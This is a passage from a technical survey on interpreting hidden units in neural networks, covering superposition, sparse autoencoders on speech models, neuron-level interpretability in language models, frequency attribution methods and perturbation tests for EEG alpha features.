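speech: (−0.5, 0.87)
music: (−0.5, −0.87)

Every sound changes u₁, and both speech and music change u₂, so neither unit has a single meaning. A later layer can still recover the three sounds:

laughter = ReLU(u₁)
speech = ReLU(−0.5·u₁ + 0.87·u₂)
music = ReLU(−0.5·u₁ − 0.87·u₂)

If only laughter is present, the results are 1, 0 and 0. If laughter and speech are both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the nonzero results still match the sounds that occurred. But if all three sounds are present, the directions cancel and every result is 0. Superposition therefore works only if few of the features are active at once.

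### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions rather than units, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on the activity of one layer. Let x be the layer's activity at one moment, written as a list of numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list f, and then turns f into an approximate copy of x:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)
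x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The W's are weights, the b's are constants and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each entry of f is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the original layer. In the two-unit example, an ideal autoencoder would have three latents, one each for laughter, speech and music.

Many different lists f could reproduce x, so training also has to favour lists that are mostly zeros. One way is to minimise

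‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|f_i|

The first term measures the error of the copy, and the second penalises activity in the latents. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but usually makes the copy worse. Another way to limit the number of active latents is to keep only the largest entries of f and set the others to zero.

Neither method uses information about meaning. Researchers hope sparse latents will be easier to understand than the original units, but they still have to find out what each latent responds to.

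### What latents in speech networks respond to

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on all 12 encoder layers of two speech networks, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper's input is a spectrogram, a table whose rows are frequency bands and whose columns are moments in time. HuBERT takes the raw recording. Each autoencoder had 6,144 latents, eight times the width of the layer it described, with about 50 active at any moment.

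Some latents responded to recognisable sounds. Aparin and colleagues searched 1,000 labelled clips for single latents that separated one kind of sound from all others, and accepted a latent if its F1 score exceeded 0.5. They found latents for laughter in HuBERT's layers 1–6 and in Whisper's layers 1, 6 and 9. Latents for sighs and sneezes appeared across layers 1–7 of both networks. Latents for whispering appeared only in HuBERT, in layers 1–5, and no latent reliably identified breathing or animal sounds.

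None of these events corresponds to a row of the spectrogram. Whisper did not have more of these latents than HuBERT despite its readable input, but the two networks were trained too differently for a fair comparison.

The labels fit the latents only loosely. The whispering latent in HuBERT's layer 4 had an F1 score of 0.6, which is what a detector would score if it missed 40% of the whispered clips and 40% of its detections were wrong. The search also picked the best of many latents and thresholds, which makes chance matches more likely.

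Many latents also depend on the random weights from which the autoencoder's training starts, which is another reason for caution. Aparin and colleagues retrained HuBERT's autoencoders from different random weights. They counted a latent as reappearing if a latent in the new autoencoder was active at mostly the same moments in speech recordings.

| HuBERT layer | Latents that reappeared (%) | Events with a matching latent |
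|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Whispering, laughter, sighs, sneezes |
| 4 | 29 | Whispering, laughter, sighs, sneezes |
| 7 | 48 | Sighs, sneezes |
| 10 | 70 | None of these |
| 12 | 51 | None of these |

The paper's general claim that more than half of the latents are stable fits the later layers, but the latents for named events come from the earlier ones. So a latent for whispering in layer 4 might not appear in another autoencoder trained on that layer.

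Other latents mark the beginning or end of speech, which depends on timing rather than on any one frequency band. Aparin and colleagues used a captioning model to describe latents automatically. It produced labels such as "birds chirping", but its descriptions of speech were too general because it had been trained mainly on music and environmental sounds. For example, it described a latent for the syllable "ba" as a man speaking.

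*AudioSAE* reports in its abstract that erasing a concept requires removing 19–27% of the latents. These figures come from an experiment on spoken vowels in HuBERT's last layer and do not apply to laughter or whispering. Aparin and colleagues ranked the latents by how well each distinguished the letter "A", removed them in that order, and retrained a classifier after every step. Removing 1,152 latents, or 19%, almost erased "A". The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the latents were gone.

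The result depends heavily on the classifier. With regularisation, which discourages large weights, removing 3–6% of the latents was enough. Aparin and colleagues warn that this figure may be too optimistic, because a regularised classifier can miss remaining information. But the classifier without regularisation was unstable because they had more latents than training examples.

In the opposite experiment, one or two latents were enough to recognise a vowel. So a latent can be a good detector for "A" even though hundreds of others also carry information about it. HuBERT's original units did just as well, so this test gives no reason to prefer the latents.

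Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the 100 autoencoder latents that best predicted these errors, and the rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11% on average over three datasets. The proportion of words that Whisper got wrong in real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A simpler method, shifting the layer's activity along a single direction without an autoencoder, reduced false detections to about 22%. The effect of adjusting the 100 latents shows that they influence Whisper's decision, but not what each one represents.

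**Pitch and timbre.** Researchers can also start with a known property of sound and test whether it can be read from the latents. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang et al., 2025) trained linear classifiers to read pitch, loudness and timbre from the latents of three models that compress sound, including EnCodec. Accuracy for pitch was 75–87%, with 66 possible answers. Accuracy for loudness, with 20 possible answers, was 56–63% in EnCodec and 17–49% in the other two models.

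Cosme-Clifford concluded that EnCodec makes some tones indistinguishable because they end up at the same frequency in its output. The pitch result suggests that a classifier combining many latents can still recover a good deal of information about pitch. But the classifier predicted one pitch at a time, so the result does not show that simultaneous tones remain distinguishable in the latents.

Timbre, by contrast, was surprisingly hard to identify from the latents. Paek and colleagues measured it by the spectral centroid, the average of a sound's frequencies weighted by their strength, which can be calculated directly from a spectrogram. Yet the classifiers identified its level only 17–46% of the time, again with 20 possible answers. A property that is easy to read in the input can therefore be hard to read in a later layer. The classifiers were linear, so they may have missed information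 that the latents encode nonlinearly.

### New evidence for single units

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on individual units too soon. They worked mainly with language models and studied the units, usually called neurons, in the stages that process each word or word fragment separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

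In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and rejected the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 that Cammarata had helped collect. Car information spreads into units that detect dogs, but no later unit reads that combination back out, so the network is not storing cars there. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture for the confusing units in the last layers. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but changed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

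In an essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many responses that seem unrelated have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how broadly one defines a single job and how much weak activity one counts.

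Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions work best for strong activations. The researchers justify focusing on these by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and they acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

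In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions on two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A list of the inputs that activate a unit can therefore make its role look less coherent than it is.

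In sensor data too, a hidden unit might respond to a low hum in one recording and a burst at 1,000 Hz in another, yet have the same effect on the prediction. Plotting the bands that activate it would show two unrelated responses, even though its effect might be simple to describe.

Other evidence is less favourable to single units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares units in AlexNet, an older image network, with the principal components of their activity, and finds that the components give more complete explanations that are easier to understand. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that groups of neurons that are active together offer better control over language models than sparse autoencoder latents do. The useful unit of description may therefore differ between networks, and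 Cammarata's own results for InceptionV1 suggest that architecture is part of the reason.

Size may also matter. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need to stay within the same 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. If smaller networks generally need a larger share of their units at once, the hidden layers of small sensor networks could be especially hard to describe. However, in Cammarata's image networks, which spanned a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones were still readable, although their units covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds. Neither study shows which pattern a network with a few dozen sinc filters would follow.

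A language model's input is text, which is more readable than any bank of filters, but researchers still disagreed for years about what its neurons represent. They made recent progress by switching neurons off, predicting when they would be active, and measuring their effects on the output. Hidden units behind a sinc layer may turn out to be just as understandable, but researchers can't determine that from the filters' cutoffs.

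## Does tracing a prediction back to bands or sensors explain the hidden features?

Studying hidden units one by one takes a lot of work, so many researchers use attribution instead, which divides a single prediction among the parts of the input by how much each contributed. Several recent methods attribute predictions to frequencies rather than to single time points. These methods work on networks with ordinary, unreadable first layers, so researchers don't need a constrained input layer to trace a prediction back to frequency bands.

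### Scores for frequencies

Most attribution methods score the individual numbers that a network receives. In a sound recording these are samples, and a high score for one sample out of 16,000 in a second explains very little. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) illustrate the problem in *Time series saliency maps* with a small network they built by hand to tell waves near 1 Hz from waves near 4 Hz. It has one low-pass and one high-pass filter, each followed by ReLU and an average over time. Scores for time points rise and fall periodically and don't reveal how the network works. Scores for frequencies are concentrated at 1 Hz for one class and at 4 Hz for the other, in proportion to how strongly the filter passes that frequency. The frequency scores describe this network correctly, but it has no later layer that could combine the two filters.

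Vielhaben and colleagues get their scores from the pair of Fourier layers that anyone can put in front of a trained network without changing its output. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the prediction and works backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until every sample x[n] has a relevance R[n]. The inserted layer allows one more step. Each sample is the sum of all the waves in the recording at that moment, so if wave k contributes w_k[n] to it, the relevance of wave k is

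R_k = Σ_n R[n] · w_k[n] / x[n]

Suppose a sample has a value of 2 and a relevance of 1. One wave contributes 3 to the value and another contributes −1. The waves then receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal. With little noise, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies, and with strong noise, 80% did. Using the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, gave 51% and 46%.

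The method can also expose shortcuts. When the researchers added noise to every training recording of the spoken digit zero, the network learned to classify 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The frequency scores were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. In a heartbeat classifier with no planted shortcut, the signal's mean had the highest score in 44.3% of test recordings, although cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the heartbeat.

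Kechris and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that compares the input with a baseline such as silence. Let T be the transform that turns a recording into frequencies z, and let F(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)) be the network's output as a function of those frequencies. For real-valued z, the score of component i is

score_i = (z_i − z′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂z_i dt

where z′ is the baseline and the derivative is taken at the point z′ + t·(z − z′). As t goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the recording, and the scores add up to the total change in the output. Fourier components are complex numbers, so Kechris and colleagues extend the formula to cover their real and imaginary parts.

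T can be any invertible, differentiable transform. For a network that detects epileptic seizures, T separated the EEG channels into statistically independent sources. Keeping only the source with the highest score changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, while keeping a random source changed it by 0.44.

Another test used a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Removing the 3% of frequencies with the highest scores changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the highest-scoring 3% of time points and 9 for random frequencies. The comparison with time points is less impressive than it looks because a heartbeat's energy is concentrated in a few frequencies but spread over all time points, so removing the top frequencies removes much more of the signal.

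### Masks

A third group of methods hides parts of the recording and checks whether the prediction changes. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) masks frequencies, or regions of time and frequency. It applies thousands of random masks and scores each region by averaging over them. Its successor, *FLEXtime*, instead learns how much of each band to keep, but uses the same mask for the whole recording.

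The newest method, which Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, lets the mask vary over time as well. A transform g turns the recording x into a table of times and frequencies. The method multiplies every entry by a mask value between 0 and 1 and converts the result back into a recording:

x_M = g⁻¹(M ∘ g(x))

The method adjusts the mask M to keep the prediction close to the original, without changing the network. It penalizes masks that keep too much of the table or change abruptly, and can also penalize keeping regions that contain almost no energy.

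Frehr and colleagues tested the new method on a network that recognises telephone keys from their tones. Each key has two tones, one for its row and one for its column. The recordings also contained noise and up to four irrelevant tones, some as loud as the real ones. On average, 97.0% of the new method's two highest-scoring regions were correct, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for relevance propagation. The new method and FreqRISE scored almost the same, 0.970 and 0.969, on a measure that takes the whole ranking into account.

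On recordings of spoken digits and of sleep, no method was best on every measure. FreqRISE did best on a common test that starts with an empty recording, adds the highest-scoring regions first and measures how quickly the network returns to the right answer. But on the sleep data, the network's average probability for the right answer rose to 0.95 with FreqRISE's partial recordings, although the network is right on only 80% of complete recordings. The selected regions can therefore lead the network to an answer it would not have given for the whole recording, so Frehr and colleagues advise caution with such measures.

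### How accurate are the scores?

Simulated data let researchers check attribution scores against a known answer. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) compared 12 attribution methods on an ordinary convolutional network, using simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes. In one task the classes differed mainly in the timing and direction of a brief response, in another in the frequency band of a burst of waves, and in the third in whether the source was in the left or right half of the brain.

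One evaluation of attribution methods for EEG networks measured how much of each method's score fell where the researchers had placed the signal, and whether the scores changed when they shuffled the training labels or randomised the network's weights. Scores that stay the same after such changes can't describe what the network learned. The plain gradient, the most common choice in the EEG studies they reviewed, often located the signal well but gave similar maps after both changes. Relevance propagation, gradient times input and DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline input, did well on both tests.

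GradCAM, which scores the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, was among the best at locating sources on the scalp but poor at identifying their timing, because pooling had made those maps coarse. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal also warn that it can't produce scores for electrodes when an early layer has combined them, as happens in many EEG networks.

The frequency task tested whether attribution found when the burst occurred, not which band it was in. The study counted a score as correct if it fell within the burst's time window, so a method could get full marks without showing whether the burst was at 8–13 Hz or 14–30 Hz. The telephone tones and the four-frequency task are better evidence of whether attribution identifies the right band, though both used small networks and artificial signals.

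With real recordings, the methods often disagree. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks to detect each of nine diagnoses from heart recordings, using different random starting weights. They compared 12 methods and found that scores from different families hardly correlated. When they applied one method to different networks for the same diagnosis, the average correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.82, depending on the method.

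Equally accurate networks may use different parts of the heartbeat, so low agreement between them is not necessarily an error. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had the highest agreement, but its maps still correlated with the originals after the researchers randomised all of a network's weights. Some of its consistency must therefore come from the recordings and not from what the networks learned.

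Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025), in *What does my network learn?*, found similar disagreement for EEG. Two networks decoded responses to images and sounds about equally well, but the times and electrodes that appeared important depended on both the network and the attribution method. The researchers rated maps as more interpretable the more closely they resembled the EEG. Such maps are easier to read, but they may not reflect what the network computed.

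### Equal scores for different computations

Even perfectly accurate scores leave out how a hidden unit combines the bands. Let a and b be the strengths of two frequency bands. One hidden unit computes the product ab, so it responds only when both bands are present. Another computes the average (a + b)/2, so either band is enough to activate it. When both bands have a strength of 1, both units output 1.

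Now apply integrated gradients with silence, (0, 0), as the baseline. On the way from the baseline to the input (1, 1), both bands have the strength t. The derivative of ab with respect to a is b, which equals t, so the score of band a for the product is

(1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ t dt = ½

For the average, the derivative is always ½, so the score is

(1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ ½ dt = ½

Band b has the same scores by symmetry, so each band gets ½ for each unit, although one unit detects a combination of the two bands and the other just adds them.

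SHAP, one of the methods in *EEG-Xplain*, gives the same result. It averages the effect of adding an input over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For the product, adding band a first changes nothing, and adding it after band b raises the output by 1, so its mean effect is ½. For the average, adding band a raises the output by ½ in either order, so its mean effect is also ½.

More recordings can reveal the difference. If only band a is present, the product gives both bands a score of 0, while the average gives band a ½. Someone comparing many recordings could notice that band a's score in the product depends on band b. But if they report only each band's share of the total, the difference disappears again, because each band gets half the credit in both units whenever the bands behave alike.

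The telephone test has the same limitation. A network could score each key by adding the strengths of its row and column tones or by multiplying them. It would choose the right key either way, and a correct mask would keep the same two tones. The test shows that the method finds the tones, but not whether any hidden unit detects a pair of them.

Attribution also can't distinguish between different hidden features that lead to the same output. The product can be written as

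ab = ¼·(a + b)² − ¼·(a − b)²

One network might compute the product of two bands, ab, in a single unit. Another might compute (a + b)² and (a − b)² in separate units, then take a quarter of their difference in the next layer. Both of these units can respond when only one band is present, unlike the single unit in the first network. Yet the two networks have the same output for every input. Integrated gradients, SHAP and masks depend only on how the output changes with the input, so their scores for the two networks are identical.

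Relevance propagation passes through the hidden layers and may give different scores, but the result is still a list of scores for the inputs. Researchers can also treat a hidden unit as the output and trace its activity back to the bands. This shows which bands contributed to that unit in a given recording, but not how the unit combined them, because a unit that multiplies them and one that averages them can have equal scores.

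### A test for combinations

To find out whether a model combines two inputs, researchers can remove everything that depends on the combination and measure what is lost. Hessel and Lee (2020) developed such a test in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* for models that classify pairs of texts and images. They replace the model f with the closest function that adds one score for the text and one for the image. Written for two inputs a and b, this additive projection is

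f̂(a, b) = mean of f(a, b′) over all b′ + mean of f(a′, b) over all a′ − mean of f(a′, b′) over all pairs

Calculating it requires running the model on every combination of inputs, including texts with images that don't belong to them.

Suppose a and b are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability, so both have a mean of zero. The table compares the product and the average with their projections.

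| a | b | Product | Projection of product | Average | Projection of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The projection removes the product entirely and leaves the average unchanged. This holds for any independent inputs with a mean of zero. If a unit squares the sum of two such inputs, a and b, the projection keeps a² and b² but removes the cross term, 2ab, which depends on both.

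Hessel and Lee first tried the projection on artificial data whose labels depended on the products of two groups of numbers. It reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also used two sets of questions about images, designed so that a model needs both the question and the image. Another network's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other.

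They then examined seven tasks based on social media posts. On six of them, the projection barely reduced the performance of the best model with interactions. In one task, judging the sentiment of tweets, a simple additive model was 76.1% accurate and a nonlinear model 80.9%. The nonlinear model's projection was still 80.7% accurate, so interactions between text and image explain little of the improvement.

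This result is a reason not to assume too much mixing in sensor networks, because a particular prediction may depend very little on combinations of bands or sensors.

Hessel and Lee note that the test also works for two groups of features within one kind of input. To apply it to frequency bands, researchers could separate one band from the rest of each recording, then combine the band from each recording with the remainder of every recording. With 500 recordings, this would take 250,000 runs of the network. Many of the combined recordings would be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's behaviour on them might not be typical.

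Accuracy can also stay the same when the projection removes a combination of bands. If a and b are 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1, the projection of the product is a/2 + b/2 − ¼. It outputs ¾ when both bands are present, ¼ when one is, and −¼ when neither is. A threshold of ½ still identifies every case in which both are present, so accuracy doesn't fall, although the projection has lost a third of the output's variance. Hessel and Lee found that additive functions can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two yes-or-no inputs. The two exceptions are "the inputs differ" and "the inputs are the same." For a hidden unit, it is therefore better to compare the outputs themselves than the accuracy.

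The result also depends on the scale of the unit's output. For positive a and b, the logarithm of ab is log a + log b, so a unit that outputs this logarithm would appear purely additive. A unit that averages two bands passes the test unchanged, even though it corresponds to neither band alone. The test detects interactions between the chosen groups but doesn't identify their kind, since a product, a comparison between two bands and a lag between two electrodes could all cause a loss.

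### What attribution can support

Attribution mainly provides evidence about input dependence, one of the three claims that people make about readable networks. High scores suggest which bands or sensors affected the output for a particular recording, and removing those inputs can confirm it. Vielhaben and colleagues' noisy zeros show how useful this is, since a network that relies on background noise needs fixing whatever its hidden units represent. Attribution does not make filter parameters readable.

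Tracing a prediction back to bands or sensors can't establish what a hidden feature means, because units that compute different things can have the same scores. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their method can't reveal relevant interactions between channels because they apply it to each channel separately. Kechris and colleagues also warn that their scores alone are not definitive proof of how a model behaves.

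*EEG-Xplain* tries to interpret the scores with a large language model, which receives the important electrodes, time intervals and frequency bands and writes a report in clinical language. The language model might link a high score for 8–13 Hz at the back of the head to attention, because the medical literature does. But the EEG network might use the same band to detect closed eyes or to correct for the recording's overall amplitude, and the language model could receive identical scores in all three cases.

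## What tests would show what a hidden feature represents?

Researchers can test a hidden unit more directly than with attribution by changing one property of the recording and measuring how the unit reacts. But a latent in an EEG network may react to the removal of alpha, the brain rhythm around 10 Hz, without being an alpha feature. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) measured how misleading such a reaction can be.

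### Removing alpha from EEG

Cao and colleagues used three networks. CBraMod and REVE learned from large collections of EEG, while DINOv3 is an image network that received each recording as a picture, with electrodes along one side and time along the other. The three datasets covered imagined movement, mental arithmetic and imagined speech. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on early, middle and late layers, which gave 27 combinations of network, dataset and layer.

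They removed 8–12 Hz from the test recordings and, as a control, an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. Let f_j be how often latent j is active, as a fraction of all the short segments that the network processes. The ratio

R = mean over j of |f_j(alpha removed) − f_j(original)| / mean over j of |f_j(control removed) − f_j(original)|

is above 1 if removing alpha changes the latents more. It was above 1 in all 27 combinations and averaged 7.33.

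But alpha is much stronger than 30–34 Hz in these recordings, so removing it changes the signal more. The distance between the recordings before and after removal was 8.3, 6.1 and 3.4 times as large for alpha as for 30–34 Hz in the three datasets. Latents that reacted to any change in proportion to its size would have produced similar ratios.

Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with edits of equal size. They measured the size of an edit that turns x into x′ as

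D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²

For each recording, they kept the smaller edit unchanged and weakened the larger one by mixing the edited recording with the original, x_λ = (1 − λ)·x + λ·x′. Mixing multiplies the change by λ and D by λ², so λ = √(D_small / D_large) gives the two edits the same D. If D is 0.36 for the alpha edit and 0.01 for the control edit, λ is 1/6, and the weakened alpha edit removes only a sixth of the alpha wave's amplitude.

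With matched edits, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42. The median was 1.24, and 19 of the 27 combinations stayed above 1. The ratio was above 1 in all nine REVE combinations and averaged 1.81, while the DINOv3 average was 1.02. The ratio also varied by dataset. It was above 1 in all nine combinations with imagined speech, but in only ten of the other 18.

A latent for alpha power should also follow alpha power in recordings that nobody has edited. The researchers tested the latents that had reacted most selectively to alpha in a separate test with full-strength removals. Their correlation with alpha's share of the total power averaged −0.073, whereas an alpha detector's should be positive, and the average was negative in 23 of the 27 combinations. Ignoring the sign, the correlations averaged 0.143, compared with 0.101 for control latents that were active about as often, and they were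 higher than the controls' in every combination. These latents therefore have some connection with alpha, but a correlation of 0.143 leaves about 98% of the variance unexplained.

### Sensitivity, specificity and meaning

Cao and colleagues rank three claims about latents by the evidence each one needs. Sensitivity, or input dependence, means only that latents change when someone edits the input. Specificity means that they change more for one edit than for a range of others of the same size. Semantic interpretation is a claim about what a latent represents, such as calling it an "alpha feature".

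Their result supports slightly more than sensitivity, because removing alpha changed the latents somewhat more than removing 30–34 Hz did at equal distortion. It does not establish specificity, because 30–34 Hz was the only control band, and removing 4–8 Hz or 18–22 Hz might have changed the latents more than removing alpha did. R is also an average over all latents, so it cannot show that any single latent represents alpha. The autoencoders keep 32 latents active at a time, so whenever one drops out, another must replace it. An edit can therefore change many latents even if none of them tracks what the edit removed.

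The test recordings came from only 2, 4 and 15 people in the three datasets. Resampling these people gave a range of 1.29 to 1.49 for the average ratio, but this range measures how stable the result is among them and is weak evidence about anyone else.

### Five candidates for one unit

Suppose researchers report that a unit in the third layer of an EEG network detects alpha power, because it is most active in recordings with strong alpha. At least four other kinds of unit would show the same pattern:

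- A unit that tracks overall amplitude. Alpha usually has the highest power of any band in human EEG, as *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026) notes, so recordings with strong alpha tend to be strong overall.
- A unit that follows the phase of the 10 Hz wave and becomes active at its peaks. Stronger alpha has higher peaks.
- A unit that responds to the difference between two other bands. An alpha wave that is not a pure sine also contains energy at 20 and 30 Hz. Squaring their sum in the second layer produces a 10 Hz wave, even if the unit never receives the original one.
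- A unit that responds to eye movement. Closing the eyes causes a large, slow wave at the forehead electrodes, and alpha at the back of the head grows stronger straight afterwards.

Researchers can construct inputs for which these candidates make different predictions.

| Test | Alpha power | Overall amplitude | Phase at 10 Hz | Difference of 20 and 30 Hz | Eye movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
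| Single waves of equal amplitude, 1–45 Hz | Responds at 8–12 Hz | Responds equally to all | Responds near 10 Hz, at the peaks | No response | Responds to the slowest waves, at the forehead |
| 10 Hz wave shifted in time | No change | No change | Changes at any fixed moment | No change | No change |
| Stronger 10 Hz wave, same total power | Rises | No change | Higher peaks | Falls | Falls |
| 8–12 Hz removed, total power restored | Falls | No change | Falls | Rises slightly | Rises slightly |

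A test that presents one pure wave at a time would miss a unit that responds only to two frequencies together. Testing every pair of whole-number frequencies from 1 to 45 Hz takes another 990 inputs, which still requires little compute. Pure waves look nothing like the network's training recordings, so researchers should also add the waves to real EEG and check that the results agree.

Shifting the phase of an alpha wave can show whether a unit responds to the wave's phase or only to its strength. A 10 Hz wave repeats every 100 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond shift turns a peak into a trough. The output of a unit that computes ReLU(A·cos φ), where A is the wave's amplitude and φ its phase, then drops from A to 0. The test works only if researchers look at the unit at fixed moments, because its average over whole cycles rises with amplitude, just as it would in a unit that measures alpha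 strength.

A researcher can distinguish a detector of alpha power from a detector of overall amplitude by strengthening a 10 Hz wave while keeping the recording's total power constant. In a recording with a total power of 3, a 10 Hz wave with an amplitude of 1 contributes 0.5. Doubling that amplitude raises the wave's power to 2 and the total to 4.5, so both detectors respond more. If the researcher also reduces the power of everything else from 2.5 to 1, the total stays at 3, and only the alpha detector responds more.

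A unit that measures alpha's share of the total power would pass this test too. Researchers can distinguish it from a detector of alpha power by doubling the amplitude of the whole recording, which quadruples alpha power but leaves its share of the total unchanged.

**Removal.** Matching edits by distortion, as Cao and colleagues did, would not separate alpha power from overall amplitude. Suppose an edit removes a fraction λ of the amplitude of a band with power P. The squared distortion is λ²P, but the recording loses more power than that:

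P − (1 − λ)²·P = (2λ − λ²)·P

Dividing the power lost by the distortion gives (2 − λ)/λ. This ratio is 1 when a band is removed completely, as the control band usually was. For alpha in the imagined-movement data, the median λ was 0.12, so the ratio is about 16. A unit that measured only total power would therefore lose about 16 times as much activity in the alpha edit as in the control edit, even though both edits distorted the signal equally.

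Cao and colleagues point out that their matching does not equalise the removed energy. In another analysis, they left the edits at full strength and divided each response by the size of its edit. The average ratio was 1.32 when they measured size by distance but 0.28 when they measured it by removed energy, so some of the remaining preference for alpha could be a response to overall power. Rescaling each edited recording to its original power would remove this ambiguity, and repeating the test with control bands across the whole spectrum would test whether the preference is specific to alpha.

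### Ordinary recordings

Synthetic tests show what a unit can respond to, but researchers also need to know what activates it in practice. The recordings that activate it most strongly are a poor sample. It is better to sample recordings from every tenth of the unit's activity range, including those that leave it inactive. If the unit measures alpha power, moderate activity should go with moderate alpha. If it measures overall amplitude, the middle of the range would include recordings with tense jaw muscles and little alpha. If it responds to eye movement, the sample would include recordings with blinks.

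A unit can also fail to respond to inputs that fit its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this for latents in the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they gave another language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for ten similar passages and counted how many of the new ones activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages and 23 to at most a fifth.

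The quality of the new passages did not explain the failures. In a blind check, people judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. Tian and colleagues had already excluded most latents, including rare ones and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, so the problem could be more common among latents in general than among those they tested. The equivalent test for the alpha unit is to collect new stretches of strong alpha from other people and other electrodes, and count how often the unit fails to activate.

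The most demanding test with ordinary recordings is to write a formula for each candidate, such as a constant times alpha power, fit the constant on some people and predict the unit's activity in others. The most useful recordings are those for which the formulas give different predictions. In the seconds after someone closes their eyes, for example, a detector of eye movement should stop responding, while a detector of alpha should stay active for as long as the rhythm lasts. A formula that predicts most of the unit's activity in new people is a much better basis for naming the unit than a list of the inputs that activate it most strongly.

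### Changing the unit itself

To find out how the network uses the unit, researchers have to change the unit's activity while leaving the recording alone.

The simplest change is to set the feature's activity to zero, but the result is easy to misread. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Setting the selected neurons to zero had a similar effect on new questions, so they seemed to be part of how the model recalls capitals.

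Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activity with their values from other questions, and the answers hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, with a typical value of 2.5 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model needed that steady activity, but there was no sign that it carried information about Paris or any other city. A unit in an EEG network could likewise supply a constant that later layers depend on, and setting the unit to zero would make it look important for alpha.

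In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and set the 12 neurons to the activity they had when the model was asked only for the country. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France instead of Paris. Making the same change to random neurons never had this effect. But copying activity from an unrelated question also removed 85–92% of the typical preference for the right answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting the neurons' normal activity.

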